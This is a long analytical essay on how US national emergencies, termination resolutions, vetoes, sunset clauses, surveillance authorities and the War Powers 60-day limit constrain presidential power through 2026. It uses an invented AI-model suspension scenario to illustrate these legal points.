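Representative Joaquin Castro introduced a resolution to end the border emergency a week after President Trump declared it on 15 February 2019. The Democratic House skipped the committee stage and passed the resolution four days later. In the Republican Senate, the Armed Services Committee kept it for the full 15 days allowed, and on 14 March enough Republicans joined the Democrats to pass it by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed it the next day.

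The House failed to override the veto on 26 March. With 429 members voting, the override needed 286 votes and got 248. The Senate never voted on it because, under the Constitution, a vetoed measure must first pass again in the chamber where it began, which was the House.

Senators tried again in September, when a new six-month period had begun. Both chambers passed their resolution within 17 days of its introduction, and Trump vetoed that one too. Of the 89 senators who voted on the override this time, 53 supported it, seven short of the 60 needed. The emergency continued until January 2021, when Biden ended it by proclamation.

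When the House took up Castro's resolution in February, it also suspended the expedited procedure for any further resolution against the border emergency until the end of that Congress. This let the majority, which opposed the emergency, control when the House would vote again. The House passed the Senate's resolution in September without needing the statutory deadlines.

### COVID-19

Trump declared the COVID-19 emergency in March 2020, and Biden later extended it. The declaration let the health secretary waive certain requirements of federal health programmes. Representative Paul Gosar introduced a resolution to end the emergency in May 2021, when Democrats controlled the House. In June, about ten days after the committee's 15-day deadline, the House adopted a rule that cited his resolution by number and exempted it from the expedited procedure.

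Gosar introduced an identical resolution two days later. It had a new number, so the rule did not apply. The House responded with a second rule covering every resolution to end the COVID-19 emergency.

The Senate voted to end the emergency in March 2022, by 48 to 47, and again in November, by 62 to 36. The House's rule remained in force, and the House acted on neither resolution. Republicans took control of the House in January 2023 and passed a new resolution from Gosar on 1 February. The Senate passed it on 29 March, and Biden signed it on 10 April, almost two years after Gosar's first attempt.

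Biden could probably have kept the emergency in place by vetoing the resolution. The Senate vote of 68 to 23 was well above two-thirds, but 197 representatives had voted against the resolution, and 143 would have been enough to sustain a veto at the same attendance. The White House had also announced in January that it would let the emergency end on 11 May. In the one case where Congress succeeded, it ended the emergency about a month earlier than the president had already planned.

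### The tariff emergencies

On 1 February 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China under IEEPA, declaring emergencies that largely concerned illegal drugs. On 2 April he declared another over the trade deficit and announced tariffs of at least 10 per cent on imports from almost every trading partner. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026).

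On 6 March 2025, Representative Gregory Meeks introduced H.J.Res. 72 to end the Canada emergency. The NEA's timetable would have given the committee until 21 March to report it and required the House to vote by 24 March.

The Republican majority prevented this by changing how days were counted. On 11 March the House adopted a rule that no day in the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day under the NEA for resolutions against the emergencies of 1 February, so the committee never reached its fifteenth day. The House later adopted a similar rule for the trade-deficit emergency and extended the freeze on counting days to the end of January 2026.

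Stopping the clock has much the same effect as switching off the expedited procedure, which Democratic majorities did in 2019 and 2021. Neither requires any action by the president. A majority of the chamber can set aside a deadline that Congress has set for itself by statute, even if other members want to vote. But the House cannot use its internal rules to postpone the date on which a president's power expires.

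The House's rules did not bind the Senate, which voted 51 to 48 in April 2025 to end the Canada emergency. Four Republicans, Susan Collins, Mitch McConnell, Lisa Murkowski and Rand Paul, joined all 47 Democrats, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Senate passed a similar resolution in October. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that neither resolution had a veto-proof majority.

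Republican leaders tried to extend the freeze again in February 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted members to wait for a Supreme Court ruling on the tariffs. But a few Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat the extension, and the House voted on Meeks's resolution the next day, 342 days after he introduced it. Trump warned Republicans during the vote that opposing tariffs would hurt them at the next election. Six Republicans voted for the resolution, one Democrat voted against it, and it passed 219 to 211.

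Fortune (2026) called the vote a "largely symbolic rebuke" because undoing the tariffs would require Trump's support. With the same number of members voting, overriding a veto would have taken 287 votes in the House, 68 more than the resolution received. In April 2026, the latest action listed in The Lobby News' *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025* was still the referral to the Senate Finance Committee. By then the tariffs had ended because the Supreme Court ruled against them nine days after the House vote.

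### Learning Resources v. Trump

On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. The ruling decided two cases over the tariffs, one brought by two small businesses and the other by five small businesses and 12 states. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion, and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson joined the parts that decided the case. Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented.

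The case depended on whether the president's power to "regulate" imports under IEEPA includes the power to impose tariffs, as the government argued. Roberts replied that "regulate" appears in a list of nine verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", and that none of the others lets the president raise revenue. A tariff is a tax, and the government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the statute unconstitutional.

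#### Can Congress get a power back?

In a part of his opinion that only Gorsuch and Barrett joined, Roberts wrote that on the government's reading, a declaration of emergency would allow unlimited tariffs, and only a veto-proof majority in Congress could restrain the president. He gave this as one reason to require clear authorisation from Congress before accepting such a power.

Gorsuch went further in a separate opinion, arguing that if the Court reads a doubtful statute in the president's favour, the power "may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve", because any president who values his authority has a strong incentive to veto a law that takes it away. He had called this a "retrieval problem" when the Court heard the case in November 2025. *Delegation Running Ratchet*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, describes the same imbalance, in which Congress can hand over a power by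 a bare majority but will probably need a supermajority to recover it.

One objection is that the retrieval problem applies to every power Congress delegates to the president, as *The Tariff Case and Veto Overrides* (2025), on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, points out. If so, the problem can't show which powers Congress meant to delegate in IEEPA, and can only support reading all delegations more narrowly. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects that Congress has various ways to resist a president who threatens vetoes. Gorsuch partly agreed, accepting that Congress could use its control over spending to influence how a president exercises a power, or even to persuade him not to veto a law.

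The voting record supports Gorsuch on the border emergency, which continued even though majorities in each chamber voted twice to end it. It supports him less on emergencies in general, because Congress has rarely tried to end one, and in July 2023 the House voted overwhelmingly to keep the five it considered.

#### Limiting a power and ending an emergency

Under the ruling, the president cannot use IEEPA to impose tariffs in any emergency. But the ruling did not end the emergency declarations behind the tariffs, so Trump could still use them for other measures IEEPA allows, such as blocking imports or freezing foreign property. The government had also argued that courts cannot review a president's declaration of emergency at all, and the Court did not settle that question.

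By contrast, if the termination resolution H.J.Res. 72 had become law, it would have ended the Canada emergency and every IEEPA power that depended on it. It would have left in place the other emergencies, their tariffs, and the government's interpretation of the statute, so Trump could have declared a new emergency over Canada and tried again.

In the invented case of Northgate's model, Heron, suppose the president orders Northgate to delete the model's weights, the numbers a developer sets by training. If a court held that the power to "suspend" a model does not include destroying it, no president could order a deletion under the Model Suspension Act. But Heron would stay offline, because the emergency declaration and the order to suspend the model would remain in force.

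Courts are also slow. The lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their rulings during the appeals, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court's decision, 384 days after Trump announced them on 1 February 2025. In that time, a 90-day order suspending Heron could have expired and been renewed four times.

### What the new majorities can do

The Democratic majorities elected in November 2026 take their seats on 3 January 2027. H.J.Res. 72 expires that day unless it has become law, and members who want to end an emergency will have to introduce new resolutions.

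They will find it much easier to get floor votes. A Democratic majority in the House can decline to suspend the statutory deadlines for considering a resolution, and it can bring one to the floor within days, as it did in 2019. In the Senate, the expedited procedure removes the need for 60 votes to end debate, so a simple majority can pass a resolution. Both chambers can vote on each emergency once every six months, and dozens are in force, so they could regularly send the president resolutions to veto.

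But they cannot end an emergency that he wants to keep unless enough Republicans join them to reach two-thirds in both chambers. In 2019 neither override attempt reached 60 per cent of the votes cast. A law that only narrowed one of his emergency powers would face the same obstacle.

Majorities in both chambers can avoid a veto by passing a concurrent resolution, but this would only express their opinion. In June 2026, the House and then the Senate, by 50 to 48, passed one directing Trump to withdraw US forces from the war with Iran. CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* reported that it was the first war powers resolution of this kind to pass both chambers.

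Spending gives the majorities in Congress more leverage. The government needs new money from Congress every year, and either chamber can block that money without needing the president's signature. The majorities could also add a provision ending an emergency to a funding bill, so that the president would have to veto the whole bill to keep the emergency in force. He might do so, and both sides would then have to decide how long to leave parts of the government without money.

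## Why do declared emergencies last for decades?

About half of the national emergencies that the new Congress will inherit are more than ten years old. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Going by its notes on renewals and revocations, 47 were in force on that date. The Preamble's newsletter article *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* (2025) gave a similar figure. The status of six others on the Brennan Center's list, including the Canada emergency, is unclear because they were over a year old and the list shows no renewal, though renewals of related emergencies may cover some of them.

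| Age on 24 June 2026 | Number in force | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Over 20 years | 12 | Iran (1979), weapons of mass destruction (1994), the attacks of 11 September (2001) |
| 10 to 20 years | 12 | North Korea (2008), Libya (2011), malicious cyber activity (2015) |
| 5 to 10 years | 10 | Foreign interference in elections (2018), Hong Kong (2020), Russia (2021) |
| Under 5 years | 13 | Energy supply (2025), the trade deficit (2025), Cuba (2026) |

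Thirty of the 47 emergencies concern a particular country or region, and the rest cover subjects such as terrorism, drug trafficking and investment in sensitive foreign technology. About nine in ten invoke IEEPA, so presidents mostly use them to freeze property and restrict dealings with foreign governments, companies and individuals.

The number of emergencies in force has grown because presidents declare them faster than they end them. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2019) reported that presidents had declared 56 emergencies under IEEPA by August 2019, and that 31 were still in force. A later edition (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024) counted 69 declared by January 2024, with 39 still in force. In less than five years, presidents had declared 13 more emergencies and five had ended.

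### The Iran emergency of 1979

President Carter declared the oldest national emergency still in force on 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranians took the staff of the US embassy in Tehran hostage, and froze Iranian government assets in the United States. It was the first declaration under both the NEA and IEEPA. Iran released the hostages in January 1981 under agreements that also unfroze assets and set up arbitration for claims between the two countries.

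Every president since has kept the emergency going. President Trump renewed it for the 47th time on 3 November 2026. In the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), he gave two reasons: relations with Iran "have not yet normalized", and the two countries were still carrying out the agreements of 1981. He had used the same sentence a year earlier, in the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2025), and President Biden had used it in a notice from the White House (2024). The wording stayed the same even though the United States went to war with Iran between the last two renewals. By the end of November 2026, the US military was blockading the country, according to PBS News' *Iranians feel the pain of the U.S. military blockade, enduring electricity cuts* (2026).

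The broader US sanctions on Iran rest on a different emergency. President Clinton declared it in March 1995 and imposed more comprehensive sanctions that May, according to the Federal Register's notice of 2 March 2026. Later presidents expanded it several times, most recently in February 2026. The 1979 emergency now supports what remains of Carter's original measures while the two countries finish carrying out the 1981 agreements. A president might not need the 1979 emergency to keep those measures, because IEEPA has an exception for property subject to claims.

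### An expiry date that the president controls

The National Emergencies Act's 90-day window for renewing the Iran emergency opened on 16 August 2026. Trump signed a notice of about 200 words 11 days before the deadline. He did not have to produce new evidence or get anyone's agreement.

An expiry date limits a power by requiring someone to act to extend it. The president can extend a declared emergency himself, so the date rarely limits him.

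Of the 38 emergencies on the Brennan Center's list that had clearly ended by June 2026, presidents had revoked or terminated 32 and Congress had ended one. The other five seem to have lapsed without a renewal. They include the emergency over the 2009 flu pandemic and two that Trump declared in 2020, on electricity equipment and critical minerals, which lapsed after Biden took office. Another, which protected Russian assets connected with uranium from dismantled nuclear weapons, expired in June 2013, a year after President Obama had declared a new emergency that protected the same property. No president appears to have lost a power he wanted when any of the five lapsed.

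Even revoking an emergency may change little. In 1994, Clinton replaced a 1990 emergency on chemical and biological weapons with a wider one on weapons of mass destruction, and that emergency is still in force.

The Brennan Center notes that the 1995 Iran emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018. Obama had renewed it early, on 13 January 2017, and on this reading his one-year extension ran out before Trump issued the next notice on 12 March 2018. This is debatable, because the NEA ties expiry to the anniversary of the declaration, and Trump's notice came three days before the anniversary. If the emergency did lapse, Trump still used it for further sanctions that August.

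### Why presidents renew and Congress lets them

Renewing an emergency takes a president almost no effort and carries little risk. Casey and colleagues report that some experts consider renewal a formality, and the dates of the notices support that view. Trump renewed four emergencies on the same day, 24 March 2026, concerning South Sudan, malicious cyber activity, Russia and the trade deficit. He had declared the trade deficit emergency to impose worldwide tariffs, which the Supreme Court ruled unlawful a month before the renewal. Letting an emergency lapse is riskier, because the government or group it targets might recover frozen money and the president's opponents could accuse him of making a concession.

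Ending an emergency also becomes more disruptive as presidents issue more orders under it, because those orders generally end with it. The North Korea emergency of 2008 began as a way to continue existing restrictions, and presidents have since expanded it with five more orders. In 2003 President George W. Bush declared an emergency to protect a development fund for Iraq. Obama ended the substantive provisions of that order in 2014 but left the emergency in place. When Trump renewed it in May 2026, his notice in the Federal Register (2026) listed several later orders that had relied on it.

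This dependence on declarations goes back to the 1930s. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 originally gave the president control over commerce with wartime enemies. Congress later allowed presidents to use it in peacetime after declaring an emergency, and it became the main legal basis for Cold War sanctions. In 1977, Congress passed IEEPA to limit these powers but still required presidents to declare an emergency before using them. A president who wants to freeze a foreign official's bank account may therefore have to declare an emergency even if the case is routine.

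Congress could instead give a long-running programme permanent statutory authority. Casey and colleagues describe cases in which it authorised the use of IEEPA's powers outside a declared emergency. But Congress would have to pass a law for each programme, or a general one, while the president can renew an existing emergency with a short notice. Presidents have even used emergency declarations to maintain export controls after the statute behind them expired.

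Legislators may also prefer not to vote on emergencies. Members who vote to end one over terrorism or Iran can expect attacks at the next election, while those who vote to keep a disputed one have to defend what the president does with it. The best evidence of avoidance is that House majorities of both parties have suspended the deadlines that would have forced votes on the border, COVID-19 and tariff emergencies. The evidence is weaker for ordinary sanctions emergencies, which members may have left alone because they approved of them.

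Most of the 47 emergencies probably last because they are easy to renew and because sanctions depend on the declarations. Congress's avoidance of the issue explains more about the few that its members seriously dispute.

### The case for long sanctions emergencies

Many of the oldest emergencies serve policies that Congress supports. Casey and colleagues found that Congress had repeatedly directed presidents to impose sanctions using IEEPA. The House's votes on five sanctions emergencies in July 2023 also suggest congressional support, so it is hard to argue that presidents are defying Congress through these programmes.

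Sanctions may also need to last a long time. They are meant to change the behaviour of a government or an armed group, and a target that knows they will lapse in a year has a reason to wait. Even a one-day gap could let the target withdraw money that had been frozen for years. On this view, "emergency" has become the legal name for a standing foreign policy tool. Casey and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele, who argues that statutes like IEEPA have brought emergencies inside the constitutional order by making them part of ordinary legislation.

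This argument defends the sanctions better than it defends the declarations. Congress may support what a president is doing under an emergency without supporting what a later president will add to it. Obama declared the Venezuela emergency in March 2015 to sanction people he held responsible for the situation there. Ten years later, Trump used it to issue an order on tariffs against countries that import Venezuelan oil. He didn't need a new declaration, because successive presidents had kept the old one in force.

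A standing emergency over AI would carry the same risk. In the invented case, the president could renew the declaration of March 2028 every winter because attacks on hospitals remain possible. In 2038 a successor could use the same declaration to suspend a model that nobody had thought of when the emergency began.

### Duration and misuse

Duration is a poor measure of misuse. The 2019 border emergency lasted less than two years, but Goitein notes that Trump used it to get around Congress's repeated refusals to fund his wall. That seems a much clearer misuse than the 1979 Iran emergency, the longest on the list, which keeps a 1981 settlement going.

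The constitutional scholar Edward Corwin, whom the Congressional Research Service cites, thought that emergency conditions were too unstable or too rare to handle by rule. But if presidents describe a situation in the same sentence year after year, it is surely stable enough to handle by rule. By then Congress has had time to write a permanent law, so a very old emergency may reflect Congress's failure as much as the president's.

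It would be better to judge each use of an emergency power by what Congress has decided about it. If Congress has approved the use, as it has for many sanctions, the age of the emergency matters little. If Congress has refused, the president is using the emergency to overturn a decision that the Constitution gives to legislators, which can happen on the emergency's first day. Congress's silence is harder to interpret, but it is less of an excuse the longer Congress has had to consider the question.

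It also matters whether the measure addresses the danger the president declared. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) applies this test to the energy emergency, which Trump declared on 20 January 2025 because, he said, the country produced too little energy. Federal agencies have used the emergency to keep coal plants open and scale back environmental reviews, while the administration has tried to block wind power. Diamond argues that a government facing a real shortage wouldn't do both. The administration could reply that wind is too unreliable to relieve a shortage, but Trump offered no further explanation when he renewed the emergency in January 2026. On a single day that April, he used the emergency to make five determinations under the Defense Production Act, a law on directing industry.

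The test has to apply to individual orders because a president can misuse a real emergency. COVID-19 was plainly a real emergency, but Diamond counts Biden's use of it to cancel over $400 billion in student debt among the rare earlier abuses of emergency powers outside IEEPA.

Diamond also counts emergency orders and finds that Trump issued roughly as many outside IEEPA in the first year of his second term as any president since 2000 had issued in his whole time in office. The figures come from the Center for Applied Environmental Law and Policy, where Diamond works, and cover only executive orders and proclamations that contain the word "emergency" or "emergencies". They omit agency actions, and they also rose sharply in 2020, when the pandemic gave Trump good reason to issue such orders. A count like this can show that a president relies heavily on emergency powers, but not what he did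 with them.

Suppose the president kept Heron offline after Northgate had fixed the flaw the attackers exploited, because he wanted the company to charge the government less for its services. That would be misuse in the first month of the emergency, almost a year before the NEA's expiry date.

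## Do expiry dates written into statutes end the powers they cover?

A president can renew a declared emergency by signing a notice, but only a new law can extend an expiry date written into a statute. A majority in either chamber can therefore let the power end by refusing to pass an extension.

Expiry dates have ended some powers. The Congressional Research Service records that presidents had authority to reorganise the executive branch, on and off, for about half a century until it lapsed in 1984. But Congress has repeatedly extended the surveillance powers it made temporary after 2001, and presidents have kept export controls in place and forces in combat past statutory deadlines.

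### The PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, six weeks after the attacks of 11 September, and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire on 31 December 2005. The best known, section 215, let the FBI ask a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, to order companies to hand over business records and other items relevant to a terrorism or foreign intelligence investigation.

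In 2006 Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 Patriot Act provisions that were due to expire. It kept an expiry date for section 215 and for roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect who changes phones. The same date applied to a 2004 power to monitor foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group.

| Deadline | What Congress did | New date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2005 | Extended without changes | 3 February 2006 |
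| 3 February 2006 | Extended without changes | 10 March 2006 |
| 10 March 2006 | Made 14 provisions permanent; let companies challenge section 215 orders and required audits | 31 December 2009 |
| 31 December 2009 | Extended without changes | 28 February 2010 |
| 28 February 2010 | Extended without changes | 28 February 2011 |
| 28 February 2011 | Extended without changes | 27 May 2011 |
| 27 May 2011 | Extended without changes | 1 June 2015 |
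| 1 June 2015 | Let the powers lapse briefly, then restored them and banned bulk collection of records | 15 December 2019 |
| 15 December 2019 | Extended without changes | 15 March 2020 |
| 15 March 2020 | Passed no law | None |

The 2015 deadline is probably the best American example of a sunset clause working as intended. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the section did not authorise this. Because the section was about to expire, its defenders needed votes to keep it, whereas they could have blocked changes to a permanent section by doing nothing. Senate leaders failed to get enough votes for an extension without changes. The USA FREEDOM Act, signed on 2 June, left the records with the phone companies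 and required a specific search term for each request.

Congress did not renew the provisions before the 2020 deadline. The House approved a renewal in March and the Senate approved an amended version in May, but President Trump threatened a veto and the two chambers never agreed on a text. The provisions appear to remain lapsed in late 2026. Section 215 has reverted to its narrower pre-2001 form, which covers the records of only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car hire firms.

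However, the lapse did not end the broader power entirely. A savings clause, which preserves some uses of a law after it expires, lets officials keep using the lapsed provisions in any foreign intelligence investigation that began before the deadline, and for offences committed before it. The clause has no end date, and an investigation of a terrorist group or a foreign spy service can stay open for many years, so the FBI may still be able to seek records under the 2001 version of section 215 in an old case.

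### Section 702 and the deadline of June 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, enacted in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without a court order for each target. The collection also picks up messages between those foreigners and Americans, which the FBI can search without a warrant. Congress argues mostly about those searches.

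| Deadline | What Congress did | New date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2012 | Extended without changes | 31 December 2017 |
| 31 December 2017 | Extended without changes | 19 January 2018 |
| 19 January 2018 | Required a court order for FBI searches in some ordinary criminal cases | 31 December 2023 |
| 31 December 2023 | Extended without changes | 19 April 2024 |
| 19 April 2024 | Tightened FBI search rules and widened the range of companies covered | 20 April 2026 |
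| 20 April 2026 | Passed a short extension | 30 April 2026 |
| 30 April 2026 | Passed a short extension | 12 June 2026 |
| 12 June 2026 | Passed no law | None |

On 29 April 2026 the House voted 235 to 191 to extend section 702 for three years, but on 5 June the Senate declined, by 47 votes to 52, to take up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. By then President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, to oversee the intelligence agencies. After that, Democrats opposed any extension, CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported. House leaders then tried to move the expiry date to 2 July under a procedure that needs a two-thirds majority. The bill fell short of even a simple majority, losing 198 to 218 according to Locke Step's newsletter *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*. Members left for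 a recess, and section 702 lapsed.

Collection under FISA Section 702 continued after the law lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that any order or directive already issued stays in effect until its own expiry date. The surveillance court reportedly approved a year of collection in March 2026, and Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives 17 March 2027 as the last day. Companies must still comply until then, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. In 2008, after a predecessor law expired, the court held that it could still compel a company to obey a directive issued under that law. In November 2026 the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection, although he wanted a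 quick renewal so that companies would not start refusing to comply.

The transition rule also changed the bargaining. Supporters of section 702 warned that surveillance would "go dark" on 12 June. The Brennan Center told members of Congress that this was false and that they need not accept a bill without reforms. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, agreed that the lapse was no "horrific risk", but said in WNYC's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* that it was irresponsible to accept a risk Congress could remove. Both points seem fair. A deadline with a grace period of about nine months puts less pressure on legislators to vote for a bill they dislike, but it also lets them put off the decision.

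Section 702 was still lapsed on 4 December 2026, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Some members of both parties wanted to restore it before the new Congress took office, possibly by adding it to the annual defence bill. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that the defence bill was also in doubt, partly because of divisions over the Iran war. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports renewal, warned the administration that a law passed after January would be very different. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, said he had never felt so close to real reform.

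If a savings clause kept the invented Model Suspension Act in force for investigations already under way when it expired, the president could suspend new models for years afterward by tying each one to an old inquiry into attacks on hospitals. If the clause preserved only orders already issued, Heron's suspension would end within 90 days of the Act's expiry.

Some senators have looked to executive orders to replace lapsed surveillance powers. On 6 June 2026 Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chair the intelligence and judiciary committees, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies draft an executive order, "if necessary", to authorise surveillance that the expired law no longer covered. Richard Burr, then chairman of the intelligence committee, had claimed in 2020 that an existing executive order let the president do what the lapsed PATRIOT Act provisions allowed. An executive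 order can't force a company to hand over records, so it could replace only some of the lapsed powers. But presidents had already used emergency declarations to replace an expired statute almost completely.

### Export controls after their statute expired

The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the government require licences for exporting goods and technology with military uses. Congress set it to expire on 30 September 1983 so that legislators would revisit a subject that exporters and the defence establishment disagreed about. The disagreement continued, and the House and Senate could not settle on a new version in time. After a two-week extension, the Act lapsed on 14 October.

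That day President Reagan declared a national emergency under IEEPA and ordered the existing controls to continue. IEEPA requires an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, and Reagan found one in foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology. He was treating the effect that the statute's expiry would have had as the emergency. Presidents declared an emergency each time the Act lapsed again.

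| Act out of force | President who declared the emergency | What Congress then did |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 1983 | Reagan | Extended the Act to February 1984, then to 30 March |
| March 1984 to July 1985 | Reagan | Amended it and extended it to 1989, later to 1990 |
| September 1990 to March 1993 | George H. W. Bush | Extended it to 30 June 1994 |
| 30 June to 5 July 1994 | Clinton | Extended it to 20 August 1994 |
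| August 1994 to November 2000 | Clinton | Extended it to 20 August 2001 |
| August 2001 to August 2018 | George W. Bush | Replaced it with the Export Control Reform Act |

The Act was out of force for about 27 of the nearly 35 years between October 1983 and August 2018. During the lapses, companies still applied to the same department for the same licences under largely the same regulations.

President Ford used the same method before Reagan. When an earlier export law lapsed in 1976, he continued its regulations under the Trading with the Enemy Act, relying on old emergency declarations that included Truman's from the Korean War. The owners of a California optics firm, convicted of sending laser mirrors to the Soviet Union during the lapse, argued that the regulations had no legal basis. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 1982, in *United States v. Spawr Optical Research*.

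This weakened Congress's bargaining position in 1990. Congress passed a bill to renew and amend the Act, but the bill also required sanctions over chemical and biological weapons, and President George H. W. Bush thought these left him too little discretion. He refused to sign it and used IEEPA to keep the export controls, which he would otherwise have lost. On the same day, he dealt with chemical and biological weapons on his own terms by declaring the emergency that Clinton would widen four years later.

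Congress also had less reason to pass a replacement. The Senate passed a full one in September 2001 by 85 votes to 14, but the House never did. Because the president could keep controls on missile parts in place through an annual renewal, members did not have to act to save them. IEEPA was an imperfect substitute, with lower maximum fines for many years and weaker powers for enforcement agents, and officials complained about both. These gaps evidently put only a little pressure on Congress to act.

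The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which officials now use to restrict AI models, gave most of the controls a statutory basis with no expiry date. Presidents still kept renewing the 2001 emergency, including in 2024.

An expiry date therefore ends a power only if no other law grants the president the same authority. The president could easily keep export controls in place because IEEPA expressly covers exports and requires little more than declaring an emergency. To make the 1983 deadline binding, Congress would have had to bar the use of other emergency powers to replace the expired Act. Some would call that reckless, since controls on weapons technology would then have stopped. Few members of Congress in 1979 probably wanted that outcome, and the president's use of IEEPA prevented it.

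### The 60-day limit on unauthorised wars

Presidents have usually avoided the deadline for military action by interpreting the law that sets it. Section 5(b) of the War Powers Resolution (GovInfo) requires the president to stop using forces within 60 days after he reports, or should have reported, that he has sent them into hostilities. The limit does not apply if Congress has declared war, authorised the operation, extended the period by law or cannot meet because of an armed attack on the country. The president may take up to 30 more days if the troops' safety requires it during a prompt withdrawal.

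Congress also set itself a timetable for authorising military action. If a member introduces an authorising measure at least 30 days before the deadline, the committee must report one no later than 24 days before it, and both chambers should finish by the deadline. Congress did something similar over Lebanon in 1983, when it declared that the clock had started on 29 August and authorised the US Marines to stay for 18 months. It also authorised the wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2002 and the use of force after 11 September, so those operations were never at risk of ending at the deadline.

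In other cases the dispute has been over what the War Powers Resolution's terms mean. In 1999 the bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo lasted 78 days, and the Clinton administration maintained that Congress had authorised it by funding it, although the Resolution provides that funding alone does not count as authorisation. In 2011 the Obama administration continued air operations over Libya past the sixtieth day. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told senators that these were not "hostilities", a term the Resolution does not define, because there were no US ground troops, casualties or sustained exchanges of fire, and little risk of escalation. In autumn 2025 a Justice Department lawyer reportedly gave Congress a similar reading of missile strikes on suspected drug boats, because the people on board had little ability to return fire.

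None of those arguments fit the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a large campaign in which Iran retaliated. The Resolution's deadline was 1 May. CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* (2026) reported that Trump wrote to congressional leaders that day that the hostilities "have terminated", because the two sides had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire on 7 April. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had instead said the day before that a ceasefire pauses or stops the clock. Meanwhile, the US navy was blockading Iranian ports and more than 50,000 US service members remained in the region. In Weber's *White House claims Iran war 'terminated'*, Katherine Yon Ebright of the Brennan Center objected that nothing in the Resolution lets a president pause the clock.

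After the ceasefire collapsed, Trump notified Congress that hostilities had resumed on 7 July. The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026) reported that, on his account, this opened a new 60-day period. If the clock had only paused in April rather than ended, he would have had about 24 days left. IANS's *Trump's Iran war authority faces scrutiny* (2026) reported that senators of both parties questioned whether he was getting round the law by restarting the count.

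Even the new period ran out by mid-September, and Congress had not authorised the war. On 24 September the Senate rejected another concurrent resolution to withdraw US forces, by 49 votes to 50, according to Báo Mới's *Thượng viện Mỹ bác nghị quyết chấm dứt chiến dịch Iran*, a Vietnamese news report. It was the fourteenth war powers measure on Iran the Senate had considered since the war began. In December, Democrats were trying to stop the operations through the government funding bill instead.

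Two weaknesses in the 60-day limit explain much of this record. The limit depends on whether there are "hostilities", which the president judges first, whereas nobody could dispute that a fixed date such as 12 June had arrived. The president can also keep fighting past the limit without cooperation from anyone outside the executive branch. A company that doubts an expired surveillance law can refuse to comply and force the government to go to court, but soldiers do not have that option. When members of Congress sued over Kosovo, a federal appeals court held in 2000 that they had no standing.

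An order suspending an AI model is closer to surveillance in this respect, because once the power expired, Northgate could switch Heron back on and the government would need another legal basis to stop it. But if the Model Suspension Act allowed suspensions for "60 days of active attacks" instead of setting an end date, the president could say that days without attacks did not count toward the 60.

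### What researchers have found about temporary laws

Legal scholars disagree about whether Congress should use expiry dates so often. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), Jacob Gersen argued that they suit new and poorly understood risks. A legislature that acts soon after a shock knows little and may overreact, and a temporary law makes it decide again with better information. Temporary laws also shift influence from the Congress that passes them to the one that decides whether to renew them.

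Rebecca Kysar replied in *Lasting Legislation* (2011) that this is too hopeful. Her main evidence was tax law, where Congress has repeatedly renewed many "temporary" breaks. Each deadline gives lobbyists a reason to pay for access and legislators a reason to keep them waiting, and temporary measures also look cheaper in official budget forecasts than they are. The budget point has little relevance to emergency powers, but the lobbying point may apply. An AI developer that a suspension power could ruin would have a strong reason to lobby the members who vote on renewing it, and so would a competitor that benefits from the power.

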